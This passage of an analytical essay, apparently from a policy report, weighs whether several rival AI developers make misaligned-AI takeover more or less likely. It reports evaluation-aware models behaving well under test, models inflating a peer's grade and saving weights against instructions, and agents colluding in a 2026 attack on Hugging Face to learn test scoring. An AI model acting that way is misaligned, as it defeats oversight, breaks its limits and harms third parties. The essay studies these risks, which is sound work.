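A misaligned system that understands its situation will try to behave well during tests, and models now very often suspect that they are being tested. The UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered the possibility that it was in an alignment evaluation in 96 per cent of cases. A model can consider this possibility without behaving differently, but in one example from OpenAI's tests in 2025, Claude Sonnet 4 suspected role-play or a trick and disregarded both the attack and the developer's instructions.

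Suppose a misaligned model suspects it is being tested in 96 per cent of tests, behaves perfectly in those, and misbehaves in the rest. Twenty independent tests would have a 56 per cent chance of catching it, and a hundred would have a 98 per cent chance. In practice, running more tests would help much less, because the model would probably be fooled by the same few scenarios every time and might have nothing to gain by misbehaving in them.

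More realistic scenarios make better tests. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) place a model in a simulated frontier AI laboratory as a research assistant and check whether it sabotages safety research. They also measure whether the model can tell such tests from real use. A tester who has seen how a developer uses its models can build a more convincing simulation, and embedded assessors are better placed to do this than competitors.

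METR found GPT-5.6 Sol's open misconduct partly reassuring because if OpenAI's monitoring catches cheating and clumsy concealment, it would probably also catch systematic power-seeking. METR added that it might become more worried if later models misbehaved much less, since they might have learned to evade detection. It thinks that distinguishing better behavior from better concealment requires deep access to a company's internal systems. Testing by rivals is thus least informative about the most dangerous systems, which are good at hiding their misconduct.

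### Would a single project be harder to expose?

Davidson and Hadshar argue that a single Western project would leave fewer people with both the technical expertise and the incentive to expose malpractice. They are especially concerned about secret loyalties, where someone secretly trains a model to serve a particular person or group. Finding a hidden loyalty is much like finding a hidden goal, although a model with a secret loyalty is not misaligned in the sense used here.

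METR and the UK institute can examine frontier models without building any, which weakens the point about expertise. But some of their expertise depends on having several developers. METR has worked on risk assessments with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon. It judged that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far beyond the state of the art partly by comparing the model's benchmark scores with the general trend. If there were only one frontier project, assessors would have no other frontier models to compare with its own, or to study if the project denied them access.

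Competition may also make it awkward for developers to refuse scrutiny. Anthropic committed to embedded assessors in September 2026, and OpenAI had its own agreements by November. But both companies had also promised the White House that they would work with external auditors or evaluators, so political pressure could also explain these steps, and a government could impose the same condition on a single project. Davidson and Hadshar reply that checks on a single project would be easier to abandon because they would depend on policy rather than competitive survival. That is a fair worry, but no developer's survival depends on admitting METR today either.

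In *Two AI Futures to Choose From*, the technology writer Naam (2026) argues more broadly for many competing AIs. Naam says that widely spread capabilities provide checks and balances, and that concentrated power has proved so dangerous in the past that anyone who wants a single AI bears the burden of proof. But that history is about rulers and governments, so it bears more on people who seize power than on misaligned systems. Naam doesn't explain how one company's AI would discover a hidden goal in another's. A reader, Rod Deyo, objected that diversity isn't automatically good, citing the example of a world with a diversity of nuclear, biological and chemical weapons.

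### How many watchers are enough?

Suppose that each rival has a 50 per cent chance of detecting a given misaligned system, and that a misaligned system is stopped if and only if a rival detects it. The table compares the share of misaligned systems that rivals would catch with the share they must catch for several lineages to be as safe as a lone project, when each lineage has a 20 per cent chance of being misaligned. In the last column, 30 per cent of misaligned systems are undetectable by any rival, but each rival detects enough of the others to catch half overall.

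| Lineages | Share they must catch | Share caught if rivals have separate blind spots | Share caught if rivals have shared blind spots |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 47% | 50% | 50% |
| 3 | 64% | 75% | 64% |
| 4 | 73% | 88% | 68% |
| 5 | 78% | 94% | 70% |

If rivals have separate blind spots, each new developer catches enough problems to offset the risk it adds. If their blind spots are shared, two lineages are slightly safer than one, three are about as safe as one, and four or five are less safe. In the shared case, extra watchers add little further benefit by the third or fourth lineage, while the number of systems to watch keeps rising.

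These detection rates are generous for companies that see only one another's released products. If each rival instead has a 10 per cent chance of detecting a misaligned system, two rivals catch 19 per cent of such systems and four catch 34 per cent. Ten lineages would catch only 61 per cent, when they would need to catch 89 per cent to offset the risk from the extra lineages. In this case the benefit keeps growing as lineages are added, but it would offset the added risk only at 34 lineages, far more than exist. Better access would help more than extra rivals, because doubling each rival's chance of detection always catches more misaligned systems than doubling the number of rivals, and it adds no new lineages that might be misaligned.

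An outside assessor can watch a lone project too, which changes the comparison. If the assessor also catches half of all misaligned systems, the share that three lineages must catch rises from 64 to about 83 per cent. The assessor and two rivals would catch 88 per cent if all three had separate blind spots, but only 68 per cent if they shared them. With a good assessor in place, rivals are therefore worth having as watchers only if they catch what the assessor misses.

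## Would rival AI systems stop a takeover or join it?

If a developer notices in time that its system is misaligned, switching it off may be enough. But if the system has copied itself onto other computers, or runs its developer's own security, people may be unable to stop it without AI systems of their own. Cotra argues that people will increasingly need AI to protect themselves from AI, just as police need cars to catch criminals in cars. Optimists expect rival lineages to supply that protection.

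Their argument about the balance of power has four premises. (1) The rivals are about as powerful as the misaligned system. (2) At least some of them are aligned, or have goals opposed to the misaligned system's goals. (3) Systems with similar resources can hold off an attack. (4) Humans benefit when AI systems check one another. All four have to hold. Aligned rivals help little if they are too weak to resist the misaligned system, and powerful rivals add to the danger if they would rather join the takeover for a share of the gains.

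### Rivals that are too weak or too late

If a lead of a few months grows into a huge lead in capability, as Cotra expects, people might have to "rely entirely on *Claude* to protect ourselves from Claude". Cotra is interested in a law requiring companies to sell any model they use internally, as one remedy. This would stop a company from keeping its best system to itself, the danger Cotra has in mind. It would do less against a misaligned system, because the defenders would be buying another copy of the system they needed protection from.

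In Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's model, extra developers help only by shortening the second system's lag behind the first. If a defence takes longer to prepare than an attack, the first system wins even when the lag is zero, so extra developers can't help.

The two philosophers think that humanity is safer with several powerful systems than with one, but they argue provisionally that both defence and lag will probably take longer than attack. In one of their illustrations, the lag lasts months while attacks and defences take days, and the chance that one system ends up dominant is at least 92 per cent. The probabilities behind that figure are made up to show how the model works, and the model assumes that every system seeks power and that humans don't detect and disable any of them.

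A rival's model of comparable power also cannot stop an attack if it is deployed only to answer customers' questions. It needs access to the threatened networks and permission to act. Companies and governments would have to arrange this in advance, perhaps by trusting a competitor's AI with their most sensitive systems.

### Can defenders copy the attacker?

Mathematicians use a strategy-stealing argument to prove that the second player has no winning strategy in certain symmetrical board games. If the second player had one, the first player could make any opening move and then follow that strategy as if playing second. An extra move never hurts in these games, so both players would win, which is impossible.

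The alignment researcher Paul Christiano (2019) applied the idea to AI in *The strategy-stealing assumption*. He assumed that for any strategy a misaligned AI could use to gain influence over the long-term future, people with similar resources and aligned AI could use a similar one to gain a similar amount. If the misaligned AI could gain influence by making money, building factories or doing research, aligned AIs could do the same on people's behalf. Under this assumption, if one of five equally powerful lineages were misaligned, it would end up with about a fifth of the influence, which would be a serious loss but not a takeover.

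The assumption has exceptions, several of which Christiano lists himself. It requires aligned AI that is as capable as misaligned AI. If alignment makes a system slower or more expensive, its owners can't fully copy what a rival does. People also care about the present, so they will spend resources that a patient AI would invest. Christiano thought this might give misaligned systems a one-time advantage without changing his basic conclusion. He also worried that people would hand resources to misaligned AI because doing so seemed sensible at the time.

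The computer engineer Wei Dai raised a harder problem in the discussion that followed. An AI that defers to its user will carry out some of the user's strategic mistakes, while a misaligned AI can pursue its goals without that handicap. Christiano replied that a good assistant would serve what its user would want on reflection, such as staying in control and keeping options open, rather than follow every passing instruction. But an assistant that overrules its user's instructions for the user's own good is harder to correct if it has misunderstood what the user wants. A developer can make its AI more competitive by making it less obedient, but this is dangerous if nobody is sure that the AI is aligned.

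Strategy-stealing also works only for strategies that defenders can use. If a misaligned AI releases a deadly virus, an aligned AI gains nothing by releasing another.

### Is attack easier than defence?

The *offence-defence balance* is how much harder it is to protect against an attack than to carry one out with equal resources. The commenter who proposed the urn argument thinks this balance strongly favours anyone trying to destroy or subdue humanity. People die easily and permanently, whereas an AI can keep copies of itself. People also love their families, so an AI might gain control by threatening a few of them. Terrorists and assassins often succeed, even against well-guarded targets such as US presidents. Engineered pandemics and autonomous weapons also seem to favour the attacker.

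Some of these reasons are better than others. Assassins have killed four US presidents, but none of them took over the government, and a successor was in office within hours each time. Terrorists often kill people but seldom get what they want. The commenter concedes that killing everyone with current technology would be hard, and so relies mainly on extortion. But a government that expected extortion could require several officials to approve any important decision, and an aligned AI could help protect them. The argument from biology is stronger, because a defender has to protect billions of people from every plausible pathogen, while an attacker needs only one that works.

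In computer security, whether attackers or defenders have the advantage may depend on how much both sides invest. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein draw on work by Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe, who found that investment can favour the attacker at first and the defender later. Suppose a program has 20 flaws, and an attacker and a defender each have the same independent chance of finding each flaw. The attack succeeds if the attacker finds at least one flaw that the defender has missed. If the chance of finding each flaw is 1 per cent, the attack has an 18 per cent chance of success. At 50 per cent, success is almost certain. At 99 per cent, the attack's chance of success falls back to 18 per cent, because the defender has fixed nearly every flaw. Better AI could therefore make computers much less secure before it makes them more secure.

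The commenter does think some defences would work, such as destroying advanced computing infrastructure, controlling who may use it, or banning advanced AI by treaty. But these all involve a central authority deciding who can build what. If they are the only good defences, a world with many independent developers would be safe only if those developers gave up much of their independence.

### What misaligned systems could offer each other

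The second premise allows for misaligned rivals, as long as their goals are opposed. The essay *A Common-Sense Case For Mutually-Misaligned AGIs Allying Against Humans* describes the argument for relying on such rivals before disputing it. According to this argument, systems misaligned with humanity are probably misaligned with one another too, and they have no loyalty to each other. People could therefore have them supervise one another and reward the ones that expose a plot.

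AI systems with different goals can still both gain from a takeover. Suppose two misaligned systems each want control of the future, and each values its own victory at 1 and anything else at 0. If they leave humans in charge, there is a 40 per cent chance that people discover the problem and switch both off. Otherwise, each is equally likely to win, which gives each a 30 per cent chance overall. If they remove human control together and then toss a coin for the future, each has a 50 per cent chance, so both do better by cooperating even though neither cares what the other wants.

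Rival AI systems would have no reason to cooperate if their goals were exact opposites. Suppose each valued its own victory at 1, the other's at −1, and being switched off at 0. A takeover that gave each an even chance of winning would then be worth no more to either than being switched off. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers to warn of AI takeover, accepts that two such systems might betray each other. But he points out that building them would take far more control over an AI's goals than present training methods give. A developer with that much control could presumably build an aligned system instead.

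This arithmetic doesn't determine which parties form the coalition. Humans and one AI could gain by allying against the other AI, just as the two AIs could gain by allying against humans. Yudkowsky expects the AIs to exclude humans, because very advanced systems might be able to predict one another's reasoning, or inspect one another's code, well enough to cooperate on condition that the other does too. In one version of this argument, an AI commits itself never to use a certain weapon against anyone who can check that commitment and has made the same one. This can protect other AIs but not humans, who can neither check the commitment nor make the same one.

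Nobody has shown that AI systems could reliably read each other's goals. The goals of today's models are encoded in billions of numbers that their developers struggle to interpret, and a model that intended to cheat would have a strong incentive to misrepresent its goals. If an AI did learn to read another's goals, people with an aligned AI could use the same technique to find misaligned ones. The technique would be most useful to AIs plotting a takeover if no aligned system had it, or if people didn't believe the aligned system's reports.

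Two AI systems could avoid having to trust each other by jointly building a successor that pursues a mixture of both their goals, weighted by their bargaining power. The systems make roughly this deal in the *AI 2027* ending where the race continues and the American and Chinese governments lose power. Cotra cites that ending when warning about a world in which every country's military depends on AI. If the systems running the American and Chinese militaries were both severely misaligned, Cotra says, they "may" cooperate to disempower both governments even if their goals were different. In that case, even fierce rivalry between the humans would not protect them.

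Both sides of the debate also appeal to colonial history. The essay compares humanity to a pre-industrial tribe visited by two industrial nations. A critic replied that industrial nations did fight each other, and that tribes took sides. Others pointed out that European powers often fought each other furiously and still left their local allies out of the peace. The history suggests that a weaker party can gain from its rulers' quarrels for a while, especially if it has something to offer, but gives it no reason to count on a place in the settlement.

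### Drexler's case that collusion is fragile

Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his work on nanotechnology, thinks this debate starts from the wrong picture of AI. Yudkowsky imagines about twenty entities much smarter than people, and considers it hubris to expect them not to find a way to cooperate. Drexler replies that intelligence is a property of systems that perform tasks, and that such systems don't have to be minds with lasting ambitions. People can give each system a bounded task, such as designing a component or looking for weaknesses in another system's plan, with limited time and resources. He argues that collusion among such systems breaks down easily under conditions that are quite natural to arrange. He also thinks that anyone who dismisses a promising approach to safety needs something like a theorem, not general remarks about smart entities.

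Drexler would use these systems to prepare defences before anyone builds something more dangerous. The defenders would be acting first, so they could gather large physical resources, limit what a future attacker could obtain, and test their plans against AI systems told to defeat them.

Yudkowsky grants that fairly weak AI systems might fail to cooperate with each other, but he doubts they could protect the world from stronger systems that arrive six months later. He would also prefer an AI that thinks only about a narrow engineering problem to a group of AIs that spy on one another, because those AIs would have to think constantly about deception. Another participant in the discussion expected less careful researchers to build a general, highly capable system long before anyone assembled Drexler's safer collection of systems.

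Having several competing developers does not satisfy Drexler's conditions. Companies sell Claude, GPT and Gemini as general-purpose agents that work for long periods, remember earlier work and use many tools. Different owners and training make these models more diverse, which helps, but competition also pushes companies to give them more freedom and leaves less time to prepare defences. A commenter who found Drexler convincing about collusion thought preventing it would take careful design and large ensembles of systems, and agreed with Yudkowsky that two very advanced systems left to interact freely would probably collude. Three to eight frontier lineages are closer to two than to a large ensemble. However, a single developer could also build a large ensemble, so Drexler's argument is as much about how people use AI as how many companies make it.

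### A balance of power without humans

Humans could lose control even if the rivals were equally powerful, defence worked and no AI ever gained the upper hand. Yudkowsky predicts a balance of power among superintelligences, "but not with us in it". The philosopher Joe Carlsmith likewise points out that many competing systems can still disempower everyone. They don't need a shared plan, because each might take a little more control of the economy, the armed forces or the government to keep up with the others, until people had none left.

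One reply to Yudkowsky compared the AIs to lawyers. Prosecutors and defence lawyers share a jargon and deal with each other far more often than with any one defendant. The system still mostly works, partly because clients can dismiss their lawyers, judges can punish them, and the state can enforce its laws on all of them. The comparison holds only if people have similar power over AI systems.

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein think humans could keep some influence even if most of the powerful AI systems were misaligned. Small states often get what they want by joining a coalition, where they can usually offer territory, votes or resources that their larger allies need. People might do the same. They now own nearly everything and could bargain with it, but their position would weaken as AI systems came to run more of the economy.

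The fourth premise is therefore most likely to hold when some of the powerful systems are aligned, because those systems would protect human interests even if people had nothing to offer them. If all the systems are misaligned, a balance of power may only delay a takeover.

### When does joining a plot pay?

A simple calculation shows what could keep a misaligned system loyal. Let s be the chance that a takeover succeeds, f the share of the gains that the system would receive, and L what it gets by staying loyal, measured as a fraction of the total gains. If a failed plotter gets nothing, the system joins when

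s × f > L.

Better defences lower s, and greed among the plotters lowers f. People can raise L by treating loyal systems well, for instance by promising to keep running a model that reports a plot.

Every extra member of a plot is also a possible informer. If each member independently reports the plot with a probability of 10 per cent, it stays secret 81 per cent of the time with two members, 59 per cent with five and 35 per cent with ten. If the probability is 30 per cent, those figures fall to 49, 17 and 3 per cent.

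Suppose a plot succeeds whenever it stays secret, and its members share the gains equally. For a member that has decided to keep quiet, the only risk is that another member reveals the plot. Its expected gain is 45 per cent of the total in a plot of two, 13 per cent in a plot of five and 3.9 per cent in a plot of ten. If staying loyal is worth 5 per cent of the total, it should join the two smaller plots but not the largest. Plotters will therefore recruit no more members than they need. More lineages help because a plot that needs most of them is hard to keep secret, and a plot that leaves most of them out has more opponents.

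This reasoning depends on the members deciding independently, and shared training can make them decide alike. Suppose each member still has a 10 per cent chance of reporting but, as with the shared draws earlier, half the time the members share a disposition, so either all of them report or none does. The rest of the time they decide independently.

| Members | Secret if they decide independently | Secret if they share a disposition half the time | Secret if they always share a disposition |
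|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 81% | 86% | 90% |
| 5 | 59% | 75% | 90% |
| 10 | 35% | 62% | 90% |

If members always share the same disposition, ten are no more likely to expose a plot than one. A member can also treat its own silence as evidence that the others will stay silent too. With dispositions shared half the time, a silent member's expected gain from a ten-member plot rises from 3.9 to 6.9 per cent. That is more than it gets by staying loyal, so the plot becomes worth joining even though no member is less likely to report it.

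Shared training would be useful if it made every model report takeover plots. But developers would find it hard to tell whether it had worked, because a model that reports every staged plot might still fail to report a real one.

### Models that protect other models

Researchers have begun to test whether AI models will act against one another when people ask them to. In *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models*, Potter and colleagues (2026) studied eight models, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Opus 4.5 and DeepSeek V3.1. In a typical scenario, the model had to grade another AI agent's work. The work deserved a poor grade, which would lead to that agent's shutdown. In other scenarios, the model managed files on a server that held the other agent's weights.

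All eight models sometimes protected the other agent by inflating its grade, interfering with the shutdown or saving its weights against instructions. In some conditions, the rate of protection reached 99 per cent. Some models behaved better when there were signs that people were watching. The models protected an agent more if it had cooperated with them before, but they sometimes protected an uncooperative one too. Dawn Song, the Berkeley computer scientist who led the research, told Fortune, in *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (2026), that the prompt didn't mention protecting the peer. The information about their relationship came from documents the model found while working.

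The researchers suggested several explanations, including habits learned from human writing, a general reluctance to harm others and "something resembling AI solidarity" (quoted in Fortune, 2026). A follow-up study, *Peer Preservation in LLMs*, makes the solidarity explanation less likely. It repeated the main experiments with five of the models and mostly found the same pattern, though the rates for Gemini 3 Flash differed from the original rates by more than 20 percentage points. It then replaced the AI agent with a human employee who would be fired after a low score. Across the four models in this test, the human received about as much protection as the AI.

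That suggests the models weren't siding with AI against people, which is fairly good news. The result is less encouraging for anyone who wants to use models to monitor other agents, because a model that is too kind to give a failing agent a low grade may also be too kind to report one that is misbehaving. Some Claude models openly refused the task because they considered the shutdown unethical. Refusing openly is much safer than refusing secretly, but it still leaves the other agent running.

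More capable models may be more or less likely to protect their peers. Among Qwen models with 2 to 397 billion parameters, the larger ones generally protected their peers less. More time to reason made Gemini 3 Flash protect its peers more, but GPT-5.2 and Kimi K2.5 less. When Kimi K2.5 protected a peer, it almost always acknowledged in its written reasoning that this conflicted with its instructions and offered a justification, so it had not simply misunderstood the task.

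In these experiments, the agent facing shutdown had done poor work but wasn't trying to seize power, and the model judging it had nothing to gain from its survival. A model might be much less forgiving of an agent that threatened people. The experiments also varied how well the two had worked together, which is different from whether they belonged to rival lineages. If protectiveness depends on past cooperation rather than lineage, models from different companies that work together every day could become as protective of each other as models from the same company.

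### The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face

A much larger case of cooperation happened by accident. In July 2026, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on a test of hacking skills called ExploitGym and intended to keep them isolated from one another. Many of the tasks were unintentionally impossible. Some agents looked for ways to cheat, discovered other agents doing the same, and set up a message board. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents used it to exchange more than 70,000 messages and files over a few days. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, mainly to learn how the test was scored.

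The agents organised themselves quickly. One handed out hundreds of assignments, and others recruited volunteers. They developed rules for vetoing one another's plans, and after a case of mistaken identity, some began to sign their messages cryptographically. Several risked failing their own tasks to get information that could only help the others, and METR saw little sign of free-riding.

Participation rose from about 20 per cent of the agents on the board to more than 90 per cent after one agent showed that it could read files on Hugging Face's servers. That fits the calculation above, in which a higher chance of success makes joining more attractive, but some agents also appeared to have motives beyond self-interest. METR had AI agents classify why 100 agents had apparently joined during the busiest hour. Nearly all appeared to want information about the scoring, and 21 also appeared to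 want to help their peers or the group.

Many of the agents recognised that the attack was outside their task. One refused to take part, and another vetoed a plan to email a stranger for access to data. Much more often, they noted the problem and carried on. One reasoned that the task was impossible and that its peers were already taking part in the attack. METR's search of about 1,300 transcripts found only three to six agents that considered alerting people, and none that tried. If each of the 1,200 agents had independently had a 1 per cent chance of reporting the others, the chance that none would do so was less than one in 100,000, so their silence evidently had common causes. Some thought reporting wasn't their job, and some saw no easy way to do it. A developer could fix the second problem by giving every agent a simple way to contact a human.

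The incident is strong evidence against using copies of a model to police one another, but much weaker evidence about rival lineages. About 95 per cent of the agents ran one internal OpenAI model, and nearly all the rest ran GPT-5.6 Sol, another OpenAI model. They had the same kind of task, were trying to get the same thing from the scoring system and had little reason to compete. An OpenAI researcher told METR that the company had trained agents to collaborate in some circumstances. The agents could also understand one another's very terse messages immediately. METR thought this might be because they were the same or similar models doing similar work.

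Agents from rival lineages would have fewer of these advantages. Their goals might conflict, and they would have to bargain. METR found only a few cases in which one agent explicitly offered help in return for help, so the incident is almost no evidence of how well AI systems bargain. Two different models took part, however, so cooperation can spread beyond identical copies. METR also notes reports that other companies' agents have improvised message boards. If agents from several companies worked on the same impossible task on the same computers, they might well cooperate for the same reasons.

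METR had to rely on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse most of the transcripts because there were far too many for people to read. METR found that the model often adopted the point of view of the agents it was reviewing, and could not rule out that the model had deliberately misled the investigators. A second analysis by a capable model from another lineage would have been useful.

### How much does collusion change the comparison?

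Suppose again that there are three lineages, that each is independently misaligned with probability p, and that a lone project has no safeguards beyond its own alignment. Two aligned lineages oppose the misaligned one if only one is misaligned, but just one is left if two are. The table gives the share of attacks that aligned lineages must stop for three lineages to be as safe as one. The second column assumes they stop the same share whether they face one misaligned lineage or two. The third assumes two misaligned lineages always join forces and win, so its figures apply only to attacks by a single misaligned lineage.

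| p | If misaligned systems don't collude | If they always collude and win |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 63% | 70% |
| 0.2 | 60% | 75% |
| 0.4 | 53% | 89% |
| 0.6 | 47% | No success rate is enough |

When misalignment is rare, a misaligned system seldom has a partner, so the strength of the defence matters more than the risk of collusion. Someone who thinks p is 0.1 can accept nearly all of Yudkowsky's argument and still prefer three lineages, if two aligned systems can usually defeat a misaligned one. When misalignment is common, whether several lineages are safer than one can depend on whether misaligned systems collude. A high p is a reason to want several lineages if they don't. But if they do, three lineages are more dangerous than one once p is above one half, even with a perfect defence against single attackers.

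## Does competition between powerful systems remove the margin for safety?

Suppose no AI has taken over, and several very capable systems from different developers run companies, manage power grids and advise governments. Even if the systems mostly do what their owners want, they and their owners will sometimes make mistakes. Pessimists expect competition to use up the *margin for safety*, which is the spare time, money and human oversight that let people notice and correct these mistakes.

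A company can keep some margin for safety by, for example, having a person approve every large payment its AI makes, or switching the AI off for a week to investigate something odd. Suppose two companies start equal, and such checks slow one of them down, reducing its growth rate by a tenth. If the other grows by 10 per cent a year, the careful company still has 45 per cent of their combined business after twenty years. If the other doubles every year, as it might in an economy run by AI, the careful company has 26 per cent after the same period.

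### Failure without a culprit

*What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (Critch, 2021) describes how competition could end in human extinction without any one person or AI being to blame. In its main story, the "Production Web", rival technology companies sell software that can do a manager's job, and businesses that don't use it fall behind. The most automated businesses, in construction, materials and utilities, increasingly trade with one another, too fast for banks and regulators to follow. They also sell people excellent products very cheaply, so nobody can show a court that they have done any harm. By the time people understand that the companies' aims conflict with human survival, everyone depends on the companies, and their facilities are too well defended to shut down. The companies gradually use up the farmland, water and oxygen that people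 need.

Critch tells the story several ways. In one version managers lose their jobs first, and in another engineers do. In a third, governments demand better reporting, but countries with looser rules attract the business, and stricter countries relax their rules or fall behind. Every version ends the same way because competitors fill any gap that a cautious company or country leaves. Critch compares this to a group of people walking to a restaurant. If one person stops, the others carry on and the straggler catches up. It may be easier to persuade the whole group to eat elsewhere than to persuade one member. Similarly, Critch thinks that aligning or closing particular AI systems may not be enough, and that people may need to reduce the competitive pressure on everyone.

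A critic asked what would go wrong at a company whose AI was aligned, since it could automate just as fully and trade just as fast while still using its profits for its shareholders. This is a good objection, and it shows that the story depends on more than speed. In Critch's version, the companies' real objectives are hidden in networks that training has tuned for productivity, so the companies are misaligned in a way nobody detects in time. If alignment were easy to achieve and check, competition would do much less damage.

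The competition in this story is also mainly between the businesses that use AI. They could all rent their software from a single developer and still race one another to remove human managers, so merging the frontier developers would not stop them. A sole supplier could, however, require human approval as a condition of use, because its customers could not switch to another supplier. A second supplier would let them switch, and a sixth would make little further difference. But a sole supplier would earn more by letting its customers automate everything, so somebody would probably have to make it impose the condition.

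### Gradual disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) gives a more general account of how people could lose control without any AI plotting against them. Economies and governments serve people partly because people vote and choose what to buy, but the researchers think the need for people's work may matter more. In the United States, wages have made up about 60 per cent of national income for over a century, and household spending makes up about 70 per cent of the economy. If AI does the work, most of the money no longer goes to workers, and businesses have less reason to make what workers want. A government funded by taxes on AI profits has less reason to listen to its citizens.

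Each of these changes makes the others harder to resist. Voters might seek laws to protect their jobs, but companies that profit from replacing them could spend some of that money on lobbying and changing public opinion. Kulveit and colleagues expect companies that keep strict human oversight to fall behind competitors, perhaps until they can't compete at all. People might remain comfortable while controlling a shrinking share of the economy, which the researchers call relative disempowerment. In absolute disempowerment, AI businesses outbid people for land and energy until many people can't afford necessities.

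Every AI in this account might do exactly what its owner asks, so the outcome isn't a misalignment catastrophe in the ordinary sense, but it could still leave AI systems with control that humans cannot reverse. However, the account is a weak argument for having a single developer, because one project that automated the whole economy would make governments just as independent of their citizens' work. Without rivals, that project might move more slowly, but people would also have fewer alternatives if they disliked the result.

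*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises such scenarios for assuming that AI progresses without interruption while human influence declines. This assumption could fail, because AI depends on chip factories and power stations that could suffer if institutions decayed. It seems easier to defend in the economic version, where the factories do well and only the people lose out.

### Would selection favour systems that seek power?

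Competition might also change the AI systems themselves. Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, argues that natural selection needs only variation, copying from one generation to the next, and differences in how well the variants spread. AI systems have all three. Suppose one company tells its AI never to break the law and another tells its AI not to get caught. The second AI can do everything the first can and also break the law when that is profitable. It will tend to earn more, and other companies will copy it. AIs that gain influence and avoid being switched off should spread for similar reasons. Some developers might build altruistic systems, but Hendrycks expects less altruistic ones to outcompete them.

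A little experimental evidence supports this. Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) found that simulated firms staffed by teams of AI agents were more effective than single agents but less aligned. A business that looked only at results would therefore choose the teams.

In *The Selfish Machine?*, Boudry and Friederich reply that AI evolves more like farm animals than like wild ones. Breeders compete hard, but their animals have become docile because breeders want them to be. AI customers likewise want obedient systems. Developers also borrow one another's ideas and redesign their systems in large jumps, so small advantages have less chance to accumulate slowly, as they do in natural selection. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) similarly argues that people select AI for usefulness, and that this gives it no reason to want to dominate anyone.

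Boudry and Friederich agree with their opponents that AIs could be a grave danger if they reproduced without human supervision. Boudry writes in Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026) that natural selection is a proven way of producing selfish and aggressive creatures, and that it works in software too.

The comparison with farm animals has a weakness, though. The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge* points out that breeders have selected for traits that don't affect their control over the animals. A cow that gives more milk is no harder to control, but AI developers select for intelligence, which could make an AI harder to control. In addition, customers can select only for the obedience they see.

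### When helping people pays

Lo and Zhao (2026), in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, model whether selection could favour AI that helps people. Each copy of an AI either spends some of its resources helping humans or uses them all to make more copies. Helping gives a lineage no advantage by itself, because a thriving human population benefits every lineage, including those that don't help. But the copies in a lineage share weights and computers, so one fault can disable many of them at once. Helping insures a lineage against such faults if people restore the helpful copies first.

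As a made-up example, suppose self-directed copies double in a normal year, while helpful ones increase by half. One year in ten, a shared fault halts growth. Only 10 per cent of the self-directed copies survive it, but people restore 80 per cent of the helpful ones. Over the long run, an entirely self-directed lineage grows by an average of 48 per cent a year and an entirely helpful one by 41 per cent. The fastest-growing lineage has about 27 per cent helpful copies and grows by 55 per cent. If 25 per cent of the self-directed copies survived the fault instead of 10, the fastest-growing lineage would have no helpful copies.

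More self-directed copies might survive because the AI had learned to repair itself, or because people couldn't tell which copies had been helpful. People might also stop checking, since it takes effort and everyone shares the benefit, so each person would rather leave it to someone else. In the model, very heavy penalties can favour systems that merely look aligned or avoid inspection if people judge behaviour imperfectly. Even when selection favours some helpfulness, it may be too little for humans to survive. But AI that cannot recover from faults without people never drives the human population to zero in this model.

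Competition between lineages puts one that helps at a disadvantage, since a rival that doesn't help can grow faster. But people can reward good behaviour after a failure only if they can choose which lineage to restore. If every hospital and power grid depended on one lineage, people would have to bring it back however it had behaved.

### One agent for everyone or one each?

Rival systems can do harm without seeking power, by getting in one another's way. In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026) compared two ways of serving a group of people who share a scarce resource. Either a single AI agent, the coordinator, served everyone, or each person had their own agent and the agents could message one another. The 77 scenarios covered four simulated settings, in which researchers shared a computing budget, programmers shared a queue for merging code before a deadline, patients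 shared a clinic's calendar, and friends shared a food order or booking.

The coordinator generally did better. Each figure below is either a percentage of the best possible result or the percentage of urgent patients who were booked in time and whose displaced patient was also rebooked.

| Setting | Opus 5, one for everyone | Opus 5, one each | Sonnet 5, one for everyone | Sonnet 5, one each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
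| Computing budget | 64% | 30% | 32% | 12% |
| Code queue | 92% | 81% | 93% | 78% |
| Clinic, with facts spread over several calls | 85% | 70% | 60% | 45% |

In the fourth setting, one person made a specific request, such as ordering only a side dish. The coordinator honoured it about twice as often as the teams did. The person's agent nearly always passed on the request, but in a third to a half of cases, the agent placing the order hadn't read the message when it paid.

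Larger teams sharing the computing budget were also more passive. When the number of agents rose from four to sixteen, the share of Sonnet 5 agents that did anything fell from 66 to 10 per cent. GPT and Qwen agents cancelled or shrank others' jobs without permission 4 to 7 times per run, whereas Opus 5 agents never did. Runs with such interference usually scored higher than other runs of the same scenario, which suggests that competition may not favour considerate agents.

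Each team in the study used a single model, so the results don't show how agents from different developers would work together. They might coordinate worse, or they might divide the work better because they wouldn't all be inclined to wait. The scores also don't capture the risk that a coordinator could be misaligned while everyone relies on it.

Simple rules removed much of the problem. In the clinic, clearer instructions about urgent patients raised the Opus 5 teams' overall success from 71 to 95 per cent, better than the coordinator's 84. When the researchers reran failed group orders, Opus 5 teams honoured the request 46 per cent of the time with no changes and 73 per cent if the software made an agent read its messages before paying. The researchers could impose this small margin for safety on every agent at once because they controlled the software. Nobody has that control over rival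 companies and armies, and Paliskara and colleagues note that such fixes won't always be available.

### A small risk every year

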